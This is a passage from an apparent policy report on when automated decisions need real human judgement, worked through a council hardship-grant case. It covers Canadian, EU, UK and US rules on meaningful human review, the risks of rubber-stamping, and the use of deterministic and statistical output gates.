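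The problem came partly from the rule, which excluded the area where the spar was clamped because Tan had expected a misleading stress peak there. The peak that caused the problem appeared at the other end, where the load was applied. In a later calculation, stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2 per cent, but Tan did not use this result to change the verdict. Any correction to the rule would have to wait for a new version and a new run, because otherwise an engineer could keep adjusting a rule until it gave the desired answer.

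Tan designed the procedure, approved the criteria and judged the unresolved results in a single run. The study therefore shows that an organisation can carry out the procedure on real engineering work, but not that the procedure catches more mistakes than ordinary engineering review. The gap in the stress rule is probably the most useful finding for other fields, because a knowledgeable person wrote that rule carefully, in advance, and still missed something important.

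### Sorting whole systems: Canada's impact levels

The Canadian government sorts entire systems by their likely effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid them by having someone sign off at the end.

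Each department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The score places the system in one of four levels. The table combines the current score bands with the directive's 2023 descriptions of how long effects last and who makes the final decision.

| Level | Score (share of maximum) | Impact | Typical effects | Final decision |
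|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A person must make it |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its proposal for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between levels II and III but described the human role more fully. At the lower levels, people would help with quality assurance and could override the system. At the higher levels, they would review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness before making the final decision. The current questionnaire guidance confirms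 that human involvement increases with the level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also states that the rule for the two highest levels is that a human makes the final decision, though it cites the 2023 text.

A published level lets residents and journalists see how seriously a department takes a system. But the "impact level" depends on much more than the harm a decision could do, because questions about data can add up to 55 points to the risk score and questions about impact up to 52. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

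Safeguards can also move a system from level III to level II. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 available risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it in level III. If its answers about safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available marks, the department deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system falls into level II. Good audit trails and consultation are valuable, but it isn't obvious that they make up for the loss of a human decision.

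More seriously, every case in a system gets the same level. If the council's system were at level II, software could refuse Ms Reed. At level III, an officer would have to decide even a £40 grant to someone who plainly met every condition.

### Sorting jobs: "When Not to Automate"

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, take a different starting point. They work at the AI research lab of the bank Santander, and they consider what an organisation loses when it automates a job. Their protocol scores a role on four risks from 0 to 1 and passes it through a series of gates:

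| Gate | The role fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a benefit below 15% | Preserve: keep the human role |
| Tacit knowledge | Risk of losing it is 0.70 or more | Preserve |
| Resilience | Risk to it is 0.70 or more | Preserve |
| Regulation | Exposure is 0.70 or more | Hybrid: AI does the work, a person supervises |
| Public trust | Risk to it is 0.70 or more | Augment: AI assists, a person decides |
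| Combined score | Weighted average is 0.60 or more | Hybrid |

A role that passes every check gets a fourth result, full automation. The last check, on the average score, catches roles with several moderate risks. A role that scores 0.65 on all four would pass each separate gate but fail on its average.

The protocol also covers tacit knowledge, which the other schemes largely leave out. This is what people learn from experience and can't fully write down. If the council stopped using officers to assess hardship, within a few years it might have nobody who could tell whether the system was assessing it well. No single file would show that loss, and hiring a new officer would not quickly repair it.

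The scores are less exact than they look. The protocol calculates the risk to tacit knowledge as 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality, where codifiability is how far someone could write the job down. If a manager rates the grants officer's job at 0.3 for codifiability, 0.6 for irreversibility and 0.8 for criticality, the result is 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.70, and the council keeps the role. If a colleague rates codifiability at 0.4 instead, the result is 0.66, and the role moves on to the next gate. The lab's own experts, who tried the protocol on simplified profiles of roles, set the weights by agreement rather than from records of what happened when banks automated those roles.

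The order of the gates can also produce a strange result, where adding a risk reduces human involvement. If a role fails only on public trust, a person keeps doing the work with help from AI. If the same role also carries high regulatory exposure, it fails at the earlier gate, and the AI does the work while a person supervises.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that many small decisions to automate can add up. Their protocol gives a warning when automated tasks account for at least 80 per cent of the time in a process, unless a regulator requires human involvement somewhere in it. For the council, though, one compulsory signature would cancel the warning, even if the officer who signed had no time to read the file.

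Under Tan's procedure, an organisation must state the basis for each approval or automatic release. Many organisations would find this too elaborate and prefer to divide decisions into automatic, human-approved and human-decided. These three groups are quicker to apply and easy for staff to remember, but the labels are less precise. "Human-approved", like "human in the loop", covers both careful review and routine clicking. "Automatic" is nearly as vague, because it covers both outputs that have passed a reliable test and outputs that nobody has tested.

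### Judging each case or judging the policy

None of these schemes fully settles where the council should use its officers' judgement. Officers could judge every application, or the council could use judgement once, to set the policy's conditions, thresholds and exceptions, and automate the rest.

Suppose that 300 otherwise eligible applicants a year have money set aside for a funeral, and that the fair decision is to ignore it. If officers judge each case and half of the files reach an officer who counts the money, about 150 people lose a grant because of who read their application. If the council adopts a rule that counts all savings, all 300 lose one. The rule does twice as much harm, but anybody can read it, and the council can correct it for all later applicants with a single vote. The officers' disagreement could continue for years because nobody could see it from a single file.

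Rules also fail when the people who write them don't foresee what will matter. The gap in Tan's stress rule was found because the rule also required a result to be stable before it could pass. A savings limit has no such safeguard, so software would refuse Ms Reed without any sign that the rule was at fault.

There is also an objection of principle. McCann argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm can restrict the discretion that lawmakers and the public expect officials to use, even though it exercises none itself. If the council's policy asks whether an applicant faces "serious hardship", the people who adopted it presumably wanted someone to think about that. A manager who quietly replaces the phrase with a £500 savings limit has changed the policy. The objection would be weaker if councillors made the same change openly, which they could do if the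 law allows it.

Whether a decision needs a person depends largely on whether people can list the relevant facts in advance. Few further facts would change the answer for a household with a low income, under £200 in savings and no working cooker. But when a household has savings, debts and a family crisis, so many other facts could change the answer that people can't list them all beforehand.

A policy with exceptions depends on somebody or something finding the exceptions. If the system looks for them in a summary that leaves out the funeral, Ms Reed's case will look ordinary. The council can reduce this risk by sending every likely refusal to an officer, whether or not the system flags it as unusual.

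The best arrangement for the council is probably for councillors to set the conditions for straightforward grants once, and for officers to judge every other case. Reading all 12,000 applications at 30 minutes each would take officers 6,000 hours a year. If 7,000 met the councillors' written conditions and were granted automatically, officers would read only the other 5,000. These would be the harder cases, but even at 45 minutes each they would take 3,750 hours, saving more than a third of the officers' time. An officer would still consider every application before it was refused.

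### The council's work, unit by unit

Applying Tan's questions to the grants gives something like this:

| Unit | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Document completeness | AI identifies the documents; officers confirm until the council has a calibrated check |
| Income calculation | AI reads the payslips, software tests the figures, and an ordinary spreadsheet adds them up |
| Hardship assessment | Software grants cases within the councillors' conditions; an officer decides the rest, with AI advice |
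| Letter | Software checks names, amounts and dates; the officer checks the reasons for a refusal |
| Exceptions | An officer decides the case; councillors decide whether to change the rule |

Checking whether documents are complete looks clerical, but a mistake can do serious harm. If the system wrongly reports that Ms Reed's bank statement is missing and closes her file, it has refused her a grant before anyone has considered her hardship. The council could let software ask for documents but treat closing a file as a refusal, which an officer must decide. Because the council handles thousands of similar files, officers can label a sample and use it to calibrate the check. They would have to repeat this after a major change to the AI model, because the old results describe the old model.

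The income calculation contains three kinds of work. An ordinary spreadsheet can add up the payslips, and AI would not improve on it. AI can usefully read the figures from a photographed payslip, and software can test the reading by checking that gross pay minus deductions equals net pay. Whether £50 a month from an applicant's sister counts as income is a policy question. Councillors can settle it with a general rule, and an officer should decide each case until they do.

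When an officer assesses hardship, the council has to choose whether the AI provides advice or a draft decision. In Ms Reed's case, a draft would recommend refusal and give reasons, which the officer could accept or change. Advice might list her savings, her note about the funeral and past decisions on similar cases, without a recommendation. The draft would save more time, but advice seems better suited to her case because the officer has to decide how the funeral affects the result and should not start from the system's recommendation.

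The checks on the letter are easy to divide badly between software and staff. If software checks the name, the amount and the appeal deadline, and an officer checks that the tone is polite, the letter could pass both checks and still give Ms Reed a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Tan warns that when an organisation directs reviewers only to what its tests don't cover, some things may be covered by neither. The officer who made the decision is the best person to compare the stated reason with the real one.

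Exceptions need a different rule from the one Tan used for the spar. Tan could leave the stress question open until a future run, but Ms Reed needs a cooker now. An officer should therefore be able to depart from a written condition in her case and record why. Canada's 2024 proposal included a similar duty for departments to document human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. If the council's records showed twenty exceptions for funeral savings in three months, councillors would have good reason to change the condition. A single exception for wedding savings would give them much less reason to change it, and an officer would have to judge the next such application afresh.

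## What the law requires of human involvement

The council's plan to let software grant straightforward applications and have officers decide the rest must also be lawful. Different rules on human involvement apply to different parties. Data protection law applies to organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act also applies to the company that supplies the system, and some American states allow only licensed clinicians to make certain refusals.

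### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing a person's behaviour.

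An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so a council in an EU country would usually need a national law authorising this before software could refuse Ms Reed.

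Putting a person at the end of the process does not necessarily avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities agreed in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision is still automated if the reviewer approves every score without considering it. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions. Uber has appealed.

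It is harder to tell who made the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In one case, a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only a general account of its method, arguing that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender would not have been able to.

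Under the SCHUFA ruling, if a council in the EU bought eligibility scores from a supplier and its officers refused almost everyone who scored badly, the supplier might legally be making the decisions. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start only once the Parliament has its own position,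 according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The UK's test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and its section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now let software make most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected about them and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

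Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may not use it in a solely automated significant decision unless the person explicitly consents, or there is both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. This matters to the council because many applicants mention an illness when explaining why they need help. If an applicant needs a fridge to store insulin, for example, it is simplest to send the file to an officer.

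In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts approving or refusing a benefit as a legal effect under the new test. The council's automatic grants are therefore significant decisions, as are its refusals. The rules may still not apply, because the ICO considers that a system isn't making a decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The councillors' resolution on cookers and fridges looks like such a rule, but the system also has to work out an applicant's income from payslips, which is closer to analysing personal information, so a cautious council would provide the safeguards.

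According to the draft, for human involvement to be meaningful, someone must review the decision before it takes effect and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer needs training in how the system works and where it fails, and must consider the data behind the decision. These requirements apply for every person affected, so spot checks don't cover unchecked cases, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

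On this reading, if the council's system sends letters after two days unless an officer objects, any refusal that no officer has read is solely automated. The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, the unread refusal would not be entirely automated, because an officer had two days to stop it.

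*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), explains that human review has two legal roles in the UK. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require an organisation to provide it. If an officer considers Ms Reed's file before refusing her, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. If software refuses her, she can ask for an officer to review the decision, but she has to know she can ask, and she goes without a cooker while she waits.

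The statutory test is settled, but the ICO's guidance on it is not yet final. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and became the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code, and was collecting evidence for its AI guidance until 20 November, as A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Ministers can also make regulations that define what is or is not meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

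### What the AI Act will add

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow automated advice or miss what it omits.

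Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and the Act's own list includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act would therefore cover a Dublin council that used the grants system, but not a council in Leeds.

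These duties do not apply yet. The EU adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026, as Pala (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include one that assesses grants, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the GDPR will still apply alongside the AI Act. A supplier could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with a clear screen, good warnings and a working override button, and a council using the system could still give its officers too little time to use them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

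### American rules on businesses and insurers

California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", and the duties they impose start on 1 January 2027. The rules cover businesses, but not public bodies, that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

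The duties do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This definition is close to the UK regulator's, although the two come from different legal traditions.

Other American laws go further and specify who must decide. Health insurers often refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another suitably qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground. They must first consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the care. In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making such refusals, wholly or partly. An Arizona law passed the same year requires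 an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

These laws restrict refusals much more than approvals, as the council's plan does and for much the same reason.

A licensed doctor can sign a decision without reading the patient's file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A process like the one ProPublica described could satisfy a statute that required only a doctor's signature, so California's requirement to consider the patient's history matters.

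### Five conditions for real involvement

Although these rules differ in wording and reach, five conditions for real involvement emerge from them.

| Condition | Legal basis | What it means for Ms Reed's file |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The UK draft and California's rules expect the reviewer to consider relevant data beyond the output | The officer sees the bank statement and her note about the funeral |
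| Competence | The UK draft, the AI Act and California's rules all require it | The officer knows that the system may overlook what savings are for |
| Time | The UK draft requires review before the decision takes effect; none of the rules sets a minimum number of minutes | The officer can read the documents before the letter goes out |
| Authority | The UK draft, the AI Act and California's rules all require it | The officer can grant £400 when the system recommends refusal |
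| Actual consideration | The UK draft, California's rules and the medical-necessity laws require the person to assess the case | The officer decides whether the funeral money counts |

The first four conditions concern what the organisation provides, and only the last concerns what the officer does with it. An officer with a complete file, good training, half an hour and full authority might still click "approve" without reading anything. The requirement for time has the weakest explicit basis in law, but it follows from the other conditions, because an officer can't take account of a bank statement without time to read it.

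### Four hard cases

An approval rate alone does not show whether officers are catching the system's errors. Suppose that 99 per cent of the system's recommendations are right. Of the 5,000 files that reach officers each year, 50 would then contain a wrong recommendation. Perfect reviewers would override exactly those 50, giving an approval rate of 99 per cent. Officers who overrode 50 files at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, only half an error a year.

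Under the law, frequently agreeing with a system doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. In 2019, the UK regulator warned that reviews might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had really assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A careful council officer who often agrees with the system meets this standard if the records show which documents she opened and why she agreed. The council could also test her on copies of old files with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many she catches.

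An officer who spends ten seconds on each file could finish the council's 48 daily applications in eight minutes. Ten seconds might be enough to confirm that an applicant lives in another county, if the address settles the case, but not enough to consider whether Ms Reed faces serious hardship. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes a comparable case. A hiring tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reviews the green ones properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could see all the candidates' answers and had been trained to review every score.

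The same process can therefore give a successful candidate real human attention and a rejected candidate none. An organisation that reports an average review time could easily miss this difference, because long reviews of strong candidates would offset very short reviews of weak ones. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with thought they were using such tools only to support decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions.

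An officer who sees only the AI's summary is harder to classify. Officials have long relied on summaries written by junior colleagues, and a minister who reads a two-page briefing is still considered to have made the decision. But if the same system writes both the summary and the recommendation, it may omit from both that the savings are for a funeral, and the officer will have no reason to doubt either. A link to the original documents helps only if officers have time to open them. A summary may be enough to approve an application that is plainly within the policy, but it isn't enough for a refusal that depends on what the savings are for.

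In the last case, a person acts on a score that nobody may depart from. An officer who must refuse everyone scoring below 0.5 has no authority over the outcome, however carefully she reads each case. Under the UK test the decision is solely automated, and under the SCHUFA ruling the organisation that produced the score may have made the decision. Much the same applies if officers may depart from the score in theory but their manager warns them when they do. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should have authority to override the system and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it.

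A savings limit set by councillors would also bind the officer, but it differs from the score because residents can read it and the councillors can defend it. English public law still restricts how rigid it can be. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that a public body may adopt a rule for exercising its discretion but must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. If the council has a discretion over hardship grants, it must be willing to consider information such as Ms Reed's note about the funeral.

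### Whether requiring a human makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two problems. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. A policy can therefore make a flawed system look legitimate, because it lets an agency answer criticism by pointing to a human reviewer who cannot correct the system. For example, councillors who are uneasy about a system that ignores the purpose of people's savings may approve it once a manager assures them that an officer signs every refusal.

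In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem of human operators taking the blame for accidents they had little control over, which protects the technological system. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the crew to fly the aircraft on unreliable speed readings, and much of the blame went to the pilots.

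An officer at the council could end up in the same position. She has five minutes for each letter and a summary that omits the funeral, so she signs Ms Reed's refusal. If a newspaper reports the case, it will find her name on the file, but not the name of the manager who set the five-minute limit or the supplier whose software wrote the summary.

Data protection law partly answers Elish's argument by placing its duties on the organisation; the Dutch authority, for example, fined Uber rather than a clerk. An employer can still discipline the officer, though, and the records that the UK regulator wants could even help it do so if they show only who clicked "approve". A fairer record would also show how long the officer had, what was on her screen and how many files she had to finish that day.

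Green's objection is weaker against Ms Reed's claim to a hearing, because that claim does not depend on how many of the system's errors officers catch. Her claim supports a right to contest a decision before a person with real authority, but not a policy that only adds a signature to a letter she never gets to discuss.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail but thinks the debate focuses too much on one person facing one machine. In her view, people's ability to oversee a system depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people the decisions affect. She suggests that confident AI output may discourage professionals from asking one another for advice. A weekly meeting where officers discuss difficult refusals might therefore improve oversight more than another on-screen warning. This is plausible but theoretical, and Banks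 has not tested the remedy.

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. Merely requiring a human reviewer would no longer be enough. The public would be able to scrutinise both the justification and the evidence.

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, suggests a way to apply this idea inside an organisation, using three elements familiar from auditing. The *stated control* is the sentence in the policy, such as "an officer reviews every refusal". The *operating control* is whatever makes that happen, including the officer's training, access to documents, time and freedom to disagree. The third element is evidence that the control operated in a particular case or over a period. A reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day may satisfy the stated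 control even though the operating control hardly exists.

The council would need more evidence than a log of approvals. It could compare officers' decisions with correct answers on a set of test files, and check whether refusals change when an officer has the original documents instead of the summary. It could build on existing research that measures how often reviewers catch AI errors. But such tests need a correct answer, and there may not be one for Ms Reed's funeral money. In her case, the council can show at most that the officer saw her note, had time to think about it, was free to decide either way and gave a reason that fits the policy.

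Collecting this evidence costs money, and a small council might reasonably object to running experiments on its own staff, so the requirement should grow with what is at stake for the applicant. Under this requirement, a council that finds its officers don't catch errors has to give them more time, automate openly with the legal safeguards where the law allows it, or stop using the system for refusals, whereas a council that only has to employ a reviewer can carry on as before.

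## When checking the output is enough

The law requires a person to make some of the council's decisions, but the council can release much of its other work, including the 7,000 straightforward grants a year, after a check. An *output check* tests a finished output against a stated requirement without redoing the decision. It is much quicker than deciding afresh, but it can miss things that a person deciding the case would have noticed.

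### Five conditions

Checking the output can replace fresh judgement if someone has written down what the output must achieve, important failures are visible in the output, the check detects them, checking takes less effort than redoing the work, and there is a way to handle rejected outputs. Meeting some of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that an AI system, Aristotle, had proved Erdős Problem 728, one of many questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem's published wording was vague. The proof settled one reading, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. Members of an online forum worked out which version he had intended, and Aristotle proved it two days after the first announcement. Checking the first proof more carefully would not have helped, because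 the problem itself was unclear.

Some failures can't be seen in the output. A refusal letter to Ms Reed could give her savings correctly as £600, quote the policy accurately and explain how to appeal, and still not reveal that the system had ignored her father's funeral. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people can check an AI system's citations and factual claims against sources, but not its reasoning. In their example, a senior engineer reviewing an AI system's advice on software design can look up the documentation it cites, but can't tell whether it prefers one design because of expert practice or an outdated habit in its training data. This is true of a single output, but an organisation can learn something about a system's reasoning by comparing its answers to many slightly different cases.

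A check can also miss faults that are visible in the output. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Most had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. Some of the code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

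The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The AI systems also had only one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current systems may well do better, but a project that relied only on the tests could not tell whether they do.

An AI system saves no time if the person checking its output has to repeat the work. To check the recommendation to refuse Ms Reed, an officer would have to read the form, the bank statement and her note, which takes as long as deciding her case from scratch. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic theory based on the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu note that the first popular AI products produced things people could verify in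 seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling quickly, while the cost of verification can fall only so far because it takes people's time. More and more work would then be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms might still profit from releasing it unverified because other people would bear much of the harm. The theory doesn't measure either cost, but a council would face the same temptation if skipping a check could save thousands of hours.

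Finally, somebody has to deal with the outputs that fail. If the council kept only one grants officer, with about 1,500 working hours a year, and its check rejected 30 per cent of the 12,000 files, the officer would have 3,600 files to decide. At half an hour each, that is 1,800 hours of work. A queue would build up, and managers would be tempted to loosen the check. The problem could grow over time. Catalini and colleagues point out that people become expert enough to verify difficult work by first doing routine work, which is the part that organisations automate.

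### What a deterministic gate guarantees

A *gate* is a rule that admits an output for use or sends it to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. A deterministic gate applies a fixed test to every output. If it applies the test correctly, every output it admits meets the test, however unreliable the AI system that produced it. The gate will reject more outputs from a less reliable system. It may also reject some good outputs, which wastes officers' time.

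This guarantee depends on the information submitted. If an applicant sends somebody else's payslip, gross pay minus deductions will still equal net pay, and the application will pass. The guarantee also covers only the written test, which may differ from the real requirement. A household with £150 in savings and a broken cooker meets the councillors' conditions even if its landlord has already agreed to replace the cooker, though such a household is probably not in serious hardship.

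Mathematics has some of the strictest checks in use, but even these can test the wrong thing. A mathematician can state a problem in a formal language such as Lean, whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 such statements, run by Google DeepMind and others. Its contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the meaning of the original problem. At least 83 per cent of these errors arose in translating problems whose ordinary wording was accurate and explicit, so a clearly worded problem can still lead to a bad test.

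*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports a tiny slip in the formal statement of Erdős Problem 707, which accidentally allowed a number to be zero. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI system that was trying to prove them. When its proofs failed, the system proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone attempts a proof, and recheck it if proofs keep failing. The council could do the same with its checks, reviewing each one before use and again if letters that officers consider good keep failing it, since the check may be at fault.

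*Formal Conjectures* describes other precautions. More than a third of the collection consists of simple supporting statements, many of which test whether a definition behaves as expected. AI systems also regularly try to prove and disprove the harder statements, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in how someone wrote the problem. The council could test its conditions on old applications with obvious answers. It could also ask an AI system to invent applicants who meet every condition but plainly don't need the money, which might turn up the helpful landlord before a real case does.

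A test is more trustworthy if someone wrote it before the output existed. When OpenAI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, its formal proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical adaptations. Readers could therefore rule out that the company had worded the statement to suit its proof. A council has no such assurance if the supplier of its grants system also writes the acceptance test.

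### Statistical gates

Sometimes people can tell whether an output meets a written requirement but no program can. An officer can see whether a blurred photograph shows the right month's bank statement, but checking every photograph would take too long. An organisation can then use a statistical gate, which relies on a score that software can calculate for every case, such as the AI system's confidence that a file is complete. The gate admits files that score above a threshold and sends the rest to an officer. Officers check a sample to find out how far to trust the gate.

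The gate's performance is measured by its *coverage*, the share of cases it admits, and its *selective error*, the share of admitted cases it gets wrong. If the gate admits 700 of 1,000 files and is wrong about 7 of them, its coverage is 70 per cent and its selective error is 1 per cent. Dividing the 7 errors by all 1,000 files would give 0.7 per cent, which understates the risk to anyone relying on an admitted file. Selective error alone can also mislead, because a gate can keep it low by admitting almost nothing. Tan therefore requires a calibrated gate to meet both a limit on selective error and a minimum coverage.

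The council has to check many files to establish a low error rate. If the gate were wrong on 1 per cent of admitted files, the chance that *k* independent files were all right would be 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. For 100 files this is about 37 per cent, so 100 correct files in a row would not be unusual. The chance first drops below 5 per cent at 299 files, so after checking 299 admitted files without finding an error, the council can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 per cent. To establish a limit of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to check 2,995 files without finding an error.

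Now let the council's gate admit 70 per cent of its 12,000 files, or 8,400 a year, and let an officer need five minutes to check whether a file is complete:

| Limit on selective error | Admitted files to check, with no errors | Applications needed to supply them | Officers' time | Wrong files a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 427 (9 working days) | 25 hours | 84 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,279 (89 working days) | 250 hours | 8 |

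The gate would save officers about 700 hours a year, so the stricter test would use up more than a third of the first year's saving. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on whether the system closes the 84 people's files, which would lose them a grant, or only asks them for a document they have already sent, which would delay them by a few days.

These numbers are minimums. They apply only if the council chose the threshold before looking at the sample. If it tried ten thresholds on the same 299 files and kept the best, that threshold might have done well by chance. The numbers also apply only if officers find no errors, and a single error raises the requirement from 299 files to 473. Even a gate that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, half the 1 per cent limit, has less than a one in four chance of getting through 299 files without an error. The council should therefore plan to check more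 files than the table shows.

A limit on the overall error rate also doesn't protect every group of applicants. The gate could meet its target even if all 84 errors were among 200 people who sent handwritten documents, affecting 42 per cent of them.

### When the result expires

The sample supports a conclusion about only one system and one kind of caseload. A new version of the AI model may read documents better on average but make different mistakes or give high scores to different files, so the council has to check a new sample.

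A changed caseload can have the same effect even if nobody touches the software. If the gate is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the typed files it admits and 10 per cent of the handwritten ones, and 2 per cent of admitted files are handwritten, the overall error rate is about 0.4 per cent. If a charity then starts helping people without computers to apply and the handwritten share rises to 20 per cent, the error rate rises to about 2.2 per cent. The council would need to watch for such changes, and the simplest way is for officers to keep checking a small random sample of admitted files.

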